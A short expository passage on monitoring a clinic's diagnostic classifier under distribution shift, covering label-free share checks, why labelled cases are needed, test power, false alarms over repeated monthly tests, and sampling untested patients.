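Monitoring can catch some of these failures without labels. If the disease rate is stable, a shared change of up to 1 in the log odds keeps the overall share of tested patients between 31% and 69%. If the share falls outside this range by more than chance explains, the clinic's shift is outside the set. The conditional-independence tests can monitor several mechanisms at once if the analyst compares recent cases with the training data, but they need labels for any mechanism that involves the outcome.

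A share inside the range proves little. If doctors begin to test 57% of the sick and 43% of the healthy, the overall share is still 50%, but A's error is 43%. Only labelled cases can reveal this error. With 100 labelled cases, a one-sided test of whether the error exceeds 31%, at the 5% level, would detect an error of 43% about four times out of five. If the clinic ran this test every month on new cases and the error stayed at exactly 31%, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it should use a stricter level for each test.

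The labelled cases must also include untested patients. A clinic that learns who is sick mainly from its tests will have few confirmed diagnoses for untested patients, and all of A's missed cases are among these patients. If the clinic checks only tested patients, it will find none of these misses. To measure the error that the guarantee refers to, it would also have to follow up a random sample of untested patients, which costs money.
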